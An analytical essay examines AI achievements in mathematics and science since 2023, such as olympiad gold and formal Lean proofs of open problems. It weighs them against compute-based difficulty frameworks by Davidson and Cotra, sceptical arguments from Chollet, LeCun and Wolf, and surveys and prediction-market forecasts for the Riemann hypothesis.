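# AI results in mathematics and science since 2023 as evidence on how hard novel discovery is

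## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on ranking mental work by how hard it is for machines. Arithmetic is at the easy end, and original research is usually placed at the hard end, beyond the ordinary work of accountants, programmers and lawyers. If research needs far more computing power than office work, AI will change offices years before it changes science. If research is ranked wrongly, discoveries may come soon after AI can do office work, or even before.

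We can now test claims about how hard novel discovery is against AI results. Since 2023, AI systems have moved from school olympiad problems to machine-checked proofs of open problems (stated questions that the literature does not answer). Results in laboratory science and office work have been more mixed.

The question is where novel discovery falls in the difficulty distribution of cognitive tasks. Novel discovery means a correct and worthwhile result that nobody had before, whether a proof, a construction, a mechanism or a material. Routine expert work means tasks that trained professionals regularly do by known methods. The difficulty distribution is how cognitive tasks are spread across the levels of capability an AI needs to do them, with capability measured by the computation used in training.

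### Compute in training and compute in use

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that the adjusting takes. Raw counts from different years aren't directly comparable, because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with fewer steps, which is called algorithmic progress. Davidson (2023) therefore multiplies training compute by the efficiency gained through algorithmic progress, and calls the product effective compute, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. If one FLOP with the software of 2025 achieves as much as ten with the software of 2020, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 counts as 10²⁶ in 2020 terms.

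An order of magnitude, the unit for comparing such numbers, is a factor of ten. In the slides for a talk on the framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson estimated that effective compute had grown by about one order of magnitude a year over the previous decade. Higher spending contributed roughly half an order of magnitude a year, better algorithms 0.4, and cheaper hardware 0.1.

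Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while it works on a problem. A model can use more of it by writing out a long chain of reasoning, or by producing many attempts and keeping one. Davidson cites an OpenAI result on mathematics problems in which generating 100 solutions and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He guesses that longer thinking could cut the size of the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more.

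A task's position in a ranking by training compute also depends on how much thinking time the model gets, so a proof found through a huge search can't be compared with an office memo produced with little compute unless the ranking accounts for the search. Picking the best of 100 attempts helps only when there is a way to tell which is best. Judging them is easy enough for numerical answers or formal proofs, but may take a decade for research programmes.

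### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

Davidson wanted to know how much time would pass between AI that matters a great deal economically and AI that can do all the cognitive work people are paid for. His central quantity is the effective FLOP gap, the ratio of the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks to that needed for AI that can do 20 percent of them. He weights each task by the money people earned doing it in 2020. An AI counts as able to do a task only if organisations could profitably fit it into their work within a year of making that a priority. Davidson acknowledges that the 20 percent threshold is arbitrary. AI could reach a 5 percent threshold through a single success such as driving, and the economy might already be unrecognisable by the time AI reached 50 percent.

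His best guess for the gap is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from about one to about eight orders plausible. In his central scenario, AI can do 20 percent of tasks at 10³² effective FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶.

The main reason to expect a wide gap is that AI is much better suited to some tasks than to others. *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of Davidson's study, lists nine sources of this difference, including how much training data exists, how reliable the work has to be, how much a good memory helps, and whether checking an answer is much easier than producing it. To estimate the gap, Davidson used Lukas Finnveden's extrapolations of how the GPT language models would do on a set of benchmarks as training grew. The first benchmark passed 90 percent about four or five orders of magnitude before the last. Davidson cut this to three because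 newer training recipes get more out of each FLOP, then added two back because jobs vary more than benchmarks do.

Training method adds to the spread. AlphaStar, a system that learned to play the video game StarCraft largely by trial and error, had about as many parameters as the early language model GPT-1 but took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to train. Horizon length, or how long each training example takes, may add more. If a model can learn some tasks from examples that need ten seconds of thought but needs month-long examples for others, the lengths differ by a factor of about 100,000. Research seems likely to fall at the long end, since a project can run for months before anyone knows whether it worked. However, Davidson does not apply the horizon argument to research and gives the argument little weight.

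On the narrow side, Davidson looks at brain size. Studies suggest that a 10 percent larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. Twenty-four such steps make a brain about ten times larger and, "extrapolating heroically", add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If training compute rises with the square of model size, a tenfold larger model needs 100 times the compute. Davidson concedes that this treats ability as one quantity. Pocket calculators, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do mentally.

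The other argument for a narrow gap, which matters more for research, is about how jobs divide into subtasks. Automating only some of the subtasks in preparing a presentation, for example, may be more trouble than it is worth. Davidson offers a toy model with 100 subtasks, of which each job needs 90. AI masters the subtasks one at a time in random order, and partially automating a job becomes practical only once AI has mastered 80 of its 90. On average, a job reaches partial automation when AI has mastered about 89 of the 100 subtasks, and full automation only when it has mastered practically all of them. All jobs are therefore automated late and at nearly the same time. Research projects would be automated in the same short period if they draw on the same pool of subtasks as other professional work. But the model assumes this overlap, and much of the dispute is about whether research shares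 its subtasks with work such as accountancy.

None of this is strong evidence, and Davidson does not claim that it is. His slides give a median of three to four orders of magnitude instead of four. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the estimate rests on "a lot of hand-wavy considerations". *GATE* (2025), a later economic model of AI automation, lets users change the requirement for full automation, which seems more candid because nobody can measure that number yet.

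### A worked example

Suppose the 100 percent level requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute than the 20 percent level, and the requirement grows by the same factor with each additional 10 percent of tasks. That factor is about 3.2. If original research sits at the 60 percent mark, it needs 100 times the effective compute of the 20 percent level. If it sits in the last 5 percent, it needs between 5,600 and 10,000 times as much.

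Davidson interpolates slightly differently. The code for his model divides the gap into seven equal steps, puts three between 20 and 50 percent and four between 50 and 100 percent, and draws straight lines (in orders of magnitude) between those points. The climb is therefore slightly steeper below 50 percent than above it.

| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Effective compute relative to the 20 percent level, even spread | Same, Davidson's interpolation |
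|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 32 | 52 |
| 60% | 100 | 150 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 95% | 5,600 | 5,900 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The two columns differ by less than a factor of two, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty in the gap. If the gap is eight orders of magnitude, research at the 60 percent mark would need 10,000 times the 20 percent level, the same multiple that a four-order gap implies for the hardest task. If the gap is one order, research at the 60 percent mark would need about three times the 20 percent level.

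In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calls the interpolation method "pretty hacky", and it has at least one odd property. Someone who thinks the hardest tasks are harder than Davidson thought might raise the requirement for 100 percent of tasks and leave the requirement for 20 percent unchanged. The formula then lowers the requirement for the easiest 5 percent, although nothing about those tasks has changed.

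How long a factor of 100 takes depends on how fast effective compute grows. Davidson's original interactive model had it growing about 2.5 times a year. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later revision posted on the forum LessWrong, used newer data and estimated about 12 times a year. At the slower rate, a factor of 100 takes five years and a factor of 10,000 takes ten. At the faster rate, they take under two years and under four. The *Takeoff speeds update* also cut the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 10³² effective FLOP. A lower requirement narrows the gap, which Davidson guesses would be two or three orders of magnitude if full automation needed only 10³⁰. So even someone who puts research at the very top of the distribution must estimate how much compute the top requires before they can derive a date.

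The size of the gap also doesn't show how hard research is to automate compared with other tasks. Davidson weights tasks by wages, and mathematicians and laboratory scientists earn a tiny share of the world's pay. The gap could be eight orders of magnitude wide even if AI could solve every open problem in mathematics at the 20 percent level, or one order wide even if discovery were the last task to be automated. Davidson illustrates the framework with the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of rising water flooding a landscape with labels such as arithmetic, chess, driving, science and art. The picture is an analogy, and its heights are not based on measurements.

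Davidson considers only one branch of research, the development of AI software and hardware, and treats it as somewhat easier to automate than the economy at large. In his illustration, AI that can do 20 percent of all cognitive tasks might do 40 percent of the tasks in that branch. But much of that work is programming, and he leaves research in general out of the automation model. Judging how hard research in general is to automate therefore requires evidence about research itself.

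### Five things that people call discovery

AI results in mathematics and science since 2023 are hard to interpret as evidence about the difficulty of discovery as long as "discovery" covers everything from finding a counterexample to developing general relativity. The word refers to at least five activities, which may not be equally difficult.

One kind of discovery is settling a stated question with known tools, which means finding a combination of techniques from the literature that works. Most open problems that AI systems attempt look like this at first, though nobody knows beforehand whether the known tools will be enough.

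Connecting distant fields is a different skill. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers, using a link between elliptic curves and modular forms, two subjects that had developed separately. A language model could have an advantage here because its training data covers more of the literature than any mathematician has read. Davidson lists memorising large amounts of information among the things that favour AI.

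Theory-building means making new concepts and frameworks that explain why results hold. In the 1820s, Niels Henrik Abel settled a question by proving that no general formula in radicals solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later, Évariste Galois built a theory that explains Abel's result. He assigned each equation a group of symmetries, which determines whether the equation can be solved in radicals. Other mathematicians needed decades to find out how important the theory was.

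Discovery also involves choosing the question. David Hilbert's 1900 list of 23 problems shaped much of twentieth-century mathematics, though it contained no solutions. When a person gives an AI an open problem, the AI skips this step, so its success is not evidence that it could have chosen the problem.

Most discovery in the natural sciences involves finding facts by experiment, such as whether a molecule kills a bacterium or whether a predicted material is stable in reality. Effective compute is a poor measure of the difficulty of this work, because the slowest step may be a physical one, such as growing cells. Davidson's gap covers only cognitive tasks, the parts of work that a person could do remotely or that happen in the brain. His model of hardware research assigns about 30 percent of the input to physical equipment, which AI labour cannot replace. An AI that proposes a correct hypothesis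 has contributed to the discovery, but how much it has contributed is debatable.

Real projects mix these activities. Proving a famous conjecture may require new theory, and an experimental programme begins with choosing a question. But a result that shows AI doing one of these activities should not alone count as evidence about the others.

### What Lean checks, and what it leaves to people

Much of the evidence from mathematics involves Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof so that software checks every step. The author first writes the claim as a formal statement, for instance that for every natural number n there is a prime larger than n. The proof is then a piece of code, often thousands of lines long, that derives the claim from axioms, definitions and theorems already proved. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each inference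 follows from the rules. It applies the same check however long the proof is and whether a person or a machine wrote it. People still have to check that the formal statement, with the definitions it uses, matches the intended claim. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula copied carelessly from a paper can turn into a different and much easier claim. The assumptions may also contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them. Reading the statement is usually far less work than refereeing the proof, so a Lean proof can make even a surprising result easy to trust. The check establishes only correctness, so people who know the field must still judge whether the result is new and whether it was worth having.

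### Three views and what each predicts

The far-end view holds that discovery needs either much more effective compute than routine expert work or something that scaling does not supply. If discovery only needs more compute, it will come later, and the worked example gives the delay. If it needs an ingredient that larger training runs never produce, such as a way to form new concepts, it has no place in the difficulty distribution. Both versions predict a period in which AI handles ordinary professional tasks reliably but produces no original results of value. An AI that solved open problems while still failing at bookkeeping would count heavily against the compute version. A defender of the missing-ingredient version could reply that the problems needed only known tools, but would have to say in advance which discoveries do need the ingredient.

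On the joint-arrival view, AI becomes able to make discoveries at about the same time as it becomes able to do routine expert work. The reasoning, which is close to Davidson's toy model, is that both kinds of work depend on the same abilities, such as keeping track of a long argument, noticing one's own errors and using the literature, so the same obstacles limit both. If the view is right, the same generation of models should produce the first solid results in both, and a model that improves at one should improve at the other. A long gap between the first results in each, whichever came first, would be evidence against the view.

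According to the checkability view, the order in which AI becomes able to do tasks depends more on how easily results can be checked than on how novel they are. Easy checking helps in two ways. Developers can train a model by trial and error on any task where a program scores the attempts, and at test time a model can produce thousands of attempts if there is an easy way to pick out the good ones. The view therefore predicts that AI will manage some kinds of discovery early and others late, and likewise for routine work, with considerable overlap between the two. Formal proofs and faster algorithms should come early, along with routine programming where tests already exist. Theory-building and the choice of questions should come late, but so should a legal memo or a strategy document whose quality only an experienced person can judge. Experimental facts should come only as fast as laboratories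 can run the experiments.

Results in mathematics alone cannot show which of the three views is right. Open problems in mathematics are novel and, once someone has written a formal statement, easy to check. A run of solved ones is therefore evidence against the far-end view, at least for questions that known tools can settle, but it is consistent with both of the others. Company effort is also a confounder, because companies work on tasks where they can measure progress, and an early success in such a task may reflect that effort as much as the task itself. The best way to separate the views is to compare an open problem that is easy to check with a routine professional task that is not, using the same models and similar test-time compute. If the far-end view is right, models should succeed at the routine task first. If checkability determines the order, they should solve the open problem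 first. If the joint-arrival view is right, there should be little time between the two.

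## Arguments and forecasts that put discovery far beyond routine work

Until 2026, many AI researchers and mathematicians thought that novel discovery was far harder for AI than routine work. Most of them argued that discovery needs an ingredient that larger training runs do not supply. The main argument that it instead needs much more compute comes from Ajeya Cotra, who argued that models need more compute to learn tasks with slow feedback.

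### Recombination and accumulated error

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, separated skill from intelligence. With enough training data a system can become superb at chess and still be unable to learn draughts. Intelligence, as Chollet defines it, is how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it has not met, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it gets. Applied to discovery and to language models (systems trained to predict text), the argument runs like this:

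1. Training gives a language model a large store of patterns, which it can retrieve and blend.
2. Blending works only for tasks that lie close to the training data.
3. A discovery is new, so it lies far from the training data.
4. Larger training runs therefore improve performance on familiar kinds of task and do little for discovery.

Chollet also built a test of the second step. Each puzzle in his ARC benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. Most people do this easily, but for years language models solved almost none of the puzzles. In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 scored about 76 percent, and Chollet accepted that it was adapting to new tasks. He guessed that o3 searched through many chains of reasoning at test time. If so, the early models did lack an ability, but developers added it within five years of the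 paper.

The third step has a different weakness, which is that nobody has defined "far". When a proof joins two techniques from well-known papers, each technique is close to the data, but the combination is far from it. Unless someone measures a problem's distance from the data before the model tries it, a defender of the argument can always respond to a success by saying that the problem was close.

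Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had a more mathematical reason for calling language models a dead end. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) after another. His argument assumes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. Under these assumptions, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is right 37 percent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes LeCun's alternative, a system that learns how the world behaves and plans by predicting the results of its actions.

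The formula is correct, but the argument depends mostly on the assumption that the model can never recover from an error. A model that rereads its answer, or gets an error message from Lean, can repair the faulty step. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude produced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. With even one unrecoverable error per million lines on average, a proof that long would have had about a four in 100 million chance of being correct. LeCun's argument also isn't specific to discovery. A long audit would fail for the same reason as a long proof, so if the argument worked, it would support the joint-arrival view at least as well as the far-end view.

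### Obedient students and the relativity test

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, predicts that current trends will produce "yes-men on servers" and no scientific revolutions. Wolf got top marks throughout school because he could predict what examiners would ask, but found as a doctoral student that he was a mediocre researcher who could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He concludes that an Einstein is not a scaled-up good student, and that breakthroughs come from people who question what they have learned, as Copernicus did when he put the sun at the centre. He says developers instead train models to be agreeable assistants and grade them on hard questions with known answers.

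Wolf expected an AI to produce, fairly soon, a proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, but he said this would not count as an Einstein-level breakthrough. He also excluded move 37, the surprising move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He said the equivalent in Go would be inventing the game, a comparison he repeated to Fortune (2025). In mathematics, it would be connecting unrelated fields in a way that opens a new area of research.

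Proofs of stated problems therefore do not refute Wolf's argument. But the argument is narrow, because it concerns paradigm shifts. He estimates that these happen once or twice a year, so almost every working scientist fails his test too. An AI could make every other kind of discovery and contradict little in the essay except the remark that the rest of science is "mostly noise".

One of Wolf's examples, CRISPR, also fits his argument poorly. CRISPR is part of the immune system of bacteria, and in 2012 Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed how to use it to cut DNA at a chosen place. Wolf calls this thinking outside existing knowledge, but they applied a known mechanism to a known need, which is at least as good an example of combining existing knowledge. (He also says that the idea took 25 years, but biologists who found the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 did not know their function,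 and an immune role was proposed only in 2005.) The complaint about obedience is about what developers reward. They could reward a model for contradicting textbooks, but they would need a way to know when the textbook is wrong.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test, which is to train a model only on what physicists had written by about 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If discovery needs something that current models lack, the model should fail, however well it does on physics exams. Success would be very strong evidence against the view that discovery is far beyond routine work, because general relativity is among the greatest achievements in theory-building.

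A failure would be harder to interpret, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed, and the surviving text from before that date is a small fraction of what a modern model learns from. Part of the achievement was also easy to check. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's equations accounted for the difference. A system that could generate candidate theories could have tested them against at least this number.

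Hassabis evidently thought that AI was much closer to settling a stated question than to inventing relativity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview with the forecaster Dan Mayland, Hassabis said at the start of 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. There are seven of these problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each.

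### So much knowledge, so few discoveries

In August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models had not made a single discovery by connecting facts they had memorised. The models had memorised a large part of what people have written, and Patel argued that a moderately intelligent person who had done the same would notice useful connections, for instance that a substance known to have one effect might treat a disease known to involve the opposite. The natural inference is that the models lack whatever turns knowledge into ideas, in which case more knowledge would not help.

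The scientific literature certainly contained unnoticed connections. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder. Hardly anyone had cited both sets of papers. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support.

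But Swanson was looking for connections. A chatbot in 2023 only answered the question it was given, so it spent no test-time compute searching for connections that nobody had asked about. The search is also large, since a million facts make about 500 billion pairs. Nearly all of them are worthless, and in medicine it takes a trial to find out which ones are not. Patel's comparison with a person who has memorised everything is also a guess, because no such person exists.

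His question was still a good one, and the lack of discoveries was real evidence at the time. Even after the July 2025 olympiad, the mathematician Terence Tao said in an interview for IBM's *The mathematicians teaching AI to reason* that AI "really struggles" outside the existing literature. But the argument from a lack of discoveries lost its force as results appeared, and by November 2026 AI systems had helped to settle hundreds of open problems.

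### Slow feedback

Cotra makes her argument in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy on transformative AI (TAI). She treats training compute as roughly the product of three numbers: the compute a model uses per second of thinking, the number of training samples it needs, and the effective horizon length. Effective horizon length, a version of the horizon length in Davidson's report, is how many seconds of thinking it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, it may be about a second.

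Her short horizons run from one second to 1,000, and her long ones from a million seconds to a billion (about 12 days to 32 years). The midpoints of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about half a minute and one year. If the other two numbers stay the same, training at the long midpoint takes a million times as much compute as at the short one. This difference of six orders of magnitude is larger than Davidson's best guess for the entire effective FLOP gap. If the argument is right, AI will master work with quick feedback first and long projects much later.

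One reply is that a model might learn short tasks and then string them together, without being trained on year-long examples. Cotra herself put more weight on short horizons in a 2022 update of her forecasts. Another reply, which applies especially to mathematics, is that a proof may take a person years, but it consists of thousands of steps, and Lean can check each one in seconds.

Cotra's argument also depends on how long feedback takes, however novel the task is. Lending is routine expert work, but a bank may wait 20 years to learn whether a mortgage was a good risk. A computer can test an improved sorting algorithm immediately, even though finding one is a discovery. So although the argument belongs to the compute version of the far-end view, it fits the checkability view better.

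In science the feedback can be misleading as well as slow. In *Terence Tao*, the write-up of a March 2026 interview, Patel points out that Copernicus's model of the solar system predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older earth-centred one. A training process that rewarded accurate predictions would have rejected the better theory. Patel concludes that the theory survived because of a kind of judgement that nobody can describe well enough to train a model on.

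This seems the strongest argument for placing theory-building late, but it has a gap. Astronomers got feedback no faster than a machine would. They learned whatever judgement they had from shorter tasks and other people's books, and a language model can learn from both. The interview also covers Johannes Kepler's attempt to fit the planets' orbits around the five regular solids, a beautiful but wrong theory. Kepler dropped it after comparing it with better observations, and only later found that the orbits are ellipses. Computers can also generate ideas freely and discard those that fail.

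### Recombination, search and human scarcity

The opposing case starts from the claim that many new ideas are new combinations of old ones. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the full conjecture. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime. He said the proof combines many things that people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. If he is right, a result that experts thought was generations away needed few new ideas. But his first impression of the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis was that it uses something completely different, so recombination may not explain that proof.

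Taken too far, the claim becomes trivial, because every proof is a combination of axioms and rules of inference. The difficulty depends on how many combinations someone has to try. Ten options at each of 50 steps give 10⁵⁰ candidates, far more than any computer can check. Something has to choose the promising steps, and people call this insight when a mathematician does it. A trained model can do some of the choosing, and a checker can discard the failures, so the model doesn't have to choose nearly as well as a person who gets only a few attempts.

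In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model proposes changes to a program, another program scores the results, and the best versions go into the next round. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It improved on the best known solution to 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on eight. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Gómez-Serrano estimates that an expert in the right field could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team needed a day or two for comparable results, often in fields they did not know well. This is good evidence that search plus checking can replace months of specialist work, but the improvements were small, and the method works only on problems where a program can score an attempt.

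Another reason to distrust the original ranking is that research can be hard for people without being hard for every system. Few people can do research, and those who can have trained for a decade, but that scarcity depends on what human brains happen to be bad at. Moravec's paradox is that computers do well at some things people find very hard, such as long calculations, and badly at things people find trivial, such as moving objects around. In his interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, Mayland says he had to guard against the bias of judging difficulty by human standards when he estimated how soon AI would solve a Millennium problem.

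At most, the paradox weakens the inference that tasks hard for humans are also hard for machines. It doesn't rank tasks by how hard they are for machines, and research could still turn out to be hard for both.

### What surveys and tournaments expected of mathematics

Many machine-learning researchers also expected discovery to take AI much longer than routine work. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reported the results. The median forecast was that AI would need about 43 years, until roughly 2059, to routinely come up with and prove, on its own, theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. The median was about 34 years for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for American and Canadian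 undergraduates. The researchers expected AI to drive trucks by 2027 and work in retail by 2031.

Grace and colleagues reported the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents expected AI to produce publishable theorems in 22 years, a shorter wait than in the earlier survey. For a task new to the survey, solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium problem, they expected a wait of 27 years, the longest on the list. They expected AI to be able to build a payment website from scratch, a routine programming job, by 2028, more than two decades before it could solve a Millennium problem.

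Specialist forecasters did no better on olympiad mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament held between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in the subjects under discussion and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments. They predicted when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster answered 2035 and the median expert 2030. The superforecasters gave gold by 2025 a probability of 2.3 percent and the experts 8.6 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The experts came closer on this question, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions that had resolved by then.

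Tao told IBM that the olympiad result "came earlier than expected". He added that the comparison with school pupils was not quite fair, because an AI system can simulate several solvers working together. By then forecasters had largely adjusted their predictions to the faster progress. In July 2025 the Metaculus question *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), on a public forecasting site, showed 10 January 2026 as the expected date for a publicly available language model to win gold.

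The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. In 2025 it asked them how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Help counts if five specialists would agree that the AI's contribution was original and important and that people probably could not have produced the solution without it. The median probability for 2030 was 20.4 percent among experts and 20.5 percent among superforecasters.

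These numbers are low partly because of the Clay institute's rules. A problem counts as solved only when the institute recognizes the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute took seven years after publication to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem that mathematicians had solved by then. Mayland gave 2 percent for 2027 almost entirely because of the two-year rule. He gave 40 percent for 2030, and Hassabis's remark about a year and a half influenced his forecast most.

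### Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis

Tao told Patel, in an interview quoted by Understanding AI, that mathematicians were "pretty sure" a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. For this reason, they expected AI to have difficulty with it. If AI struggles outside the literature, as Tao thought in 2025, it should fail at such a problem. In October 2026, 35 days before the proof was announced, he suggested "maybe 2050" as the date for one. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, summarises him as expecting people to collaborate with a new kind of AI, using a new kind of mathematics.

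Other informed judgements from that summer were similar. In August 2026 Anthropic published a paper by an unreleased version of Claude on the distribution of primes, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, judged AI models nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. Scientific American may well have been right about that week, but Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof runs from 6 October to 16 November, so the lack of visible progress in August was a poor guide to how long the problem would remain unsolved.

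Several public forecasts can be compared, although their questions differ. On Metaculus, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* covers any solution, by people or machines, while *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI working alone and a peer-reviewed publication. On the play-money market Manifold, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* also requires publication, in a prestigious journal, and *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* covers a list of open problems from Wikipedia. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi reports the Metaculus dates for the Riemann hypothesis from the last months before the proof.

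| Date of forecast | Source | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Metaculus, 182 forecasters | Another Millennium problem solved before 2028 | 58% |
| January 2025 | Metaculus, 14 forecasters | AI alone solves a Millennium problem | December 2033 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 61 forecasters | Next Millennium problem solved | September 2031 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 21 forecasters | Riemann hypothesis solved | December 2059 |
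| February 2026 | Manifold, 16 traders | Riemann proof by 2028 | 25% |
| April 2026 | Manifold, 24 traders | AI solves one of 129 conjectures before 2027 | 29% |
| June 2026 | Metaculus, 17 forecasters | AI alone solves a Millennium problem | December 2035 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, in thezvi | Riemann hypothesis solved | 2040s |
| October 2026 | Tao, in thezvi | Riemann hypothesis solved | "maybe 2050" |
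| A week before the proof | Metaculus, in thezvi | Riemann hypothesis solved | About 2035 |
| Late 2026 | Superforecasters, in Understanding AI | Another Millennium problem solved by year's end | 10% |

Many of these forecasts come from a couple of dozen people or fewer, and they conflict with each other. For example, a 58 percent chance before 2028 is hard to reconcile with a median of September 2031. Mowshowitz warns that many Metaculus users leave old predictions in place, so the date users actually expected a week before the proof was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

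The forecast date for Riemann moved more than 20 years earlier in the 12 months before the proof. Well-calibrated forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that they were adjusting too little each time. The date for an AI working alone moved later, from 2033 to 2035, while AI systems won olympiad gold and disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. Some drift towards later dates is normal as time passes without the event, but here it seems to have outweighed everything the forecasters learned about AI.

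A median date also implies a probability for the near future. If the chance is the same every day, a median in mid-2035 implies a probability of about 0.9 percent for any 40-day period. When asked to forecast the proof over such a period, Claude answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. It had treated the question as idle, although being asked could have been a hint that the proof already existed.

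Some forecasts were right. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200 at even odds that a proof would exist by the end of 2026, and he won with about six weeks to spare. A writer who calls himself Myk posted a story in July 2026 in which the hypothesis is proved on 21 November. The date was probably luck, because in the same story someone claims in February 2027 that the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 to be unsolvable by any program, comes from a confusion, and three days later there is a proof that scale is a dimension of space.

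Forecasts changed a lot after the first big results. In September 2026, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, the mathematician Andrei Sobolevsky predicted in RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»* that most of the remaining Millennium problems would be solved within five to ten years, though he joked that his guess would probably be wrong. The Riemann proof then raised the prediction-market price for a resolution of P versus NP before 2028 from 5 percent to over 50. (P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the jump was an overreaction. Traders who move a price tenfold in a week on news about a different problem have no settled estimate of how hard either problem is.

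### Late dates and wrong rankings

If AI proves the Riemann hypothesis well before 2050, a forecaster who expected the proof in 2050 may have overestimated its difficulty relative to other tasks. The forecaster may instead have ranked the tasks correctly but underestimated the overall speed of AI progress, since the order stays the same if every task is completed 20 years early. Only forecasts for several tasks by the same people can distinguish these errors.

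Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey put more than 20 years between AI building a payment website and AI solving a Millennium-type problem. If AI could not yet build the website on its own when they answered, the real interval was at most about three years. Faster progress shortens every interval, but to explain this one without any error about relative difficulty, progress would have to be at least seven times faster than the respondents assumed. Alpöge guided the early stages of the proof, which weakens the comparison slightly because the survey asked about AI solving the problem.

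Choosing the example in hindsight is less of a concern than usual with the Riemann hypothesis, because it was the problem people had most often named in advance. With earlier results, as Mowshowitz notes in thezvi, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

However, some of the forecasts have not failed by their own criteria. A proof by a mathematician working with Claude does not meet the condition that an AI work alone, and a Lean file is not yet a paper in a prestigious journal. The misses are also not independent, so a dozen forecasts contradicted by one proof are closer to one surprise than to twelve.

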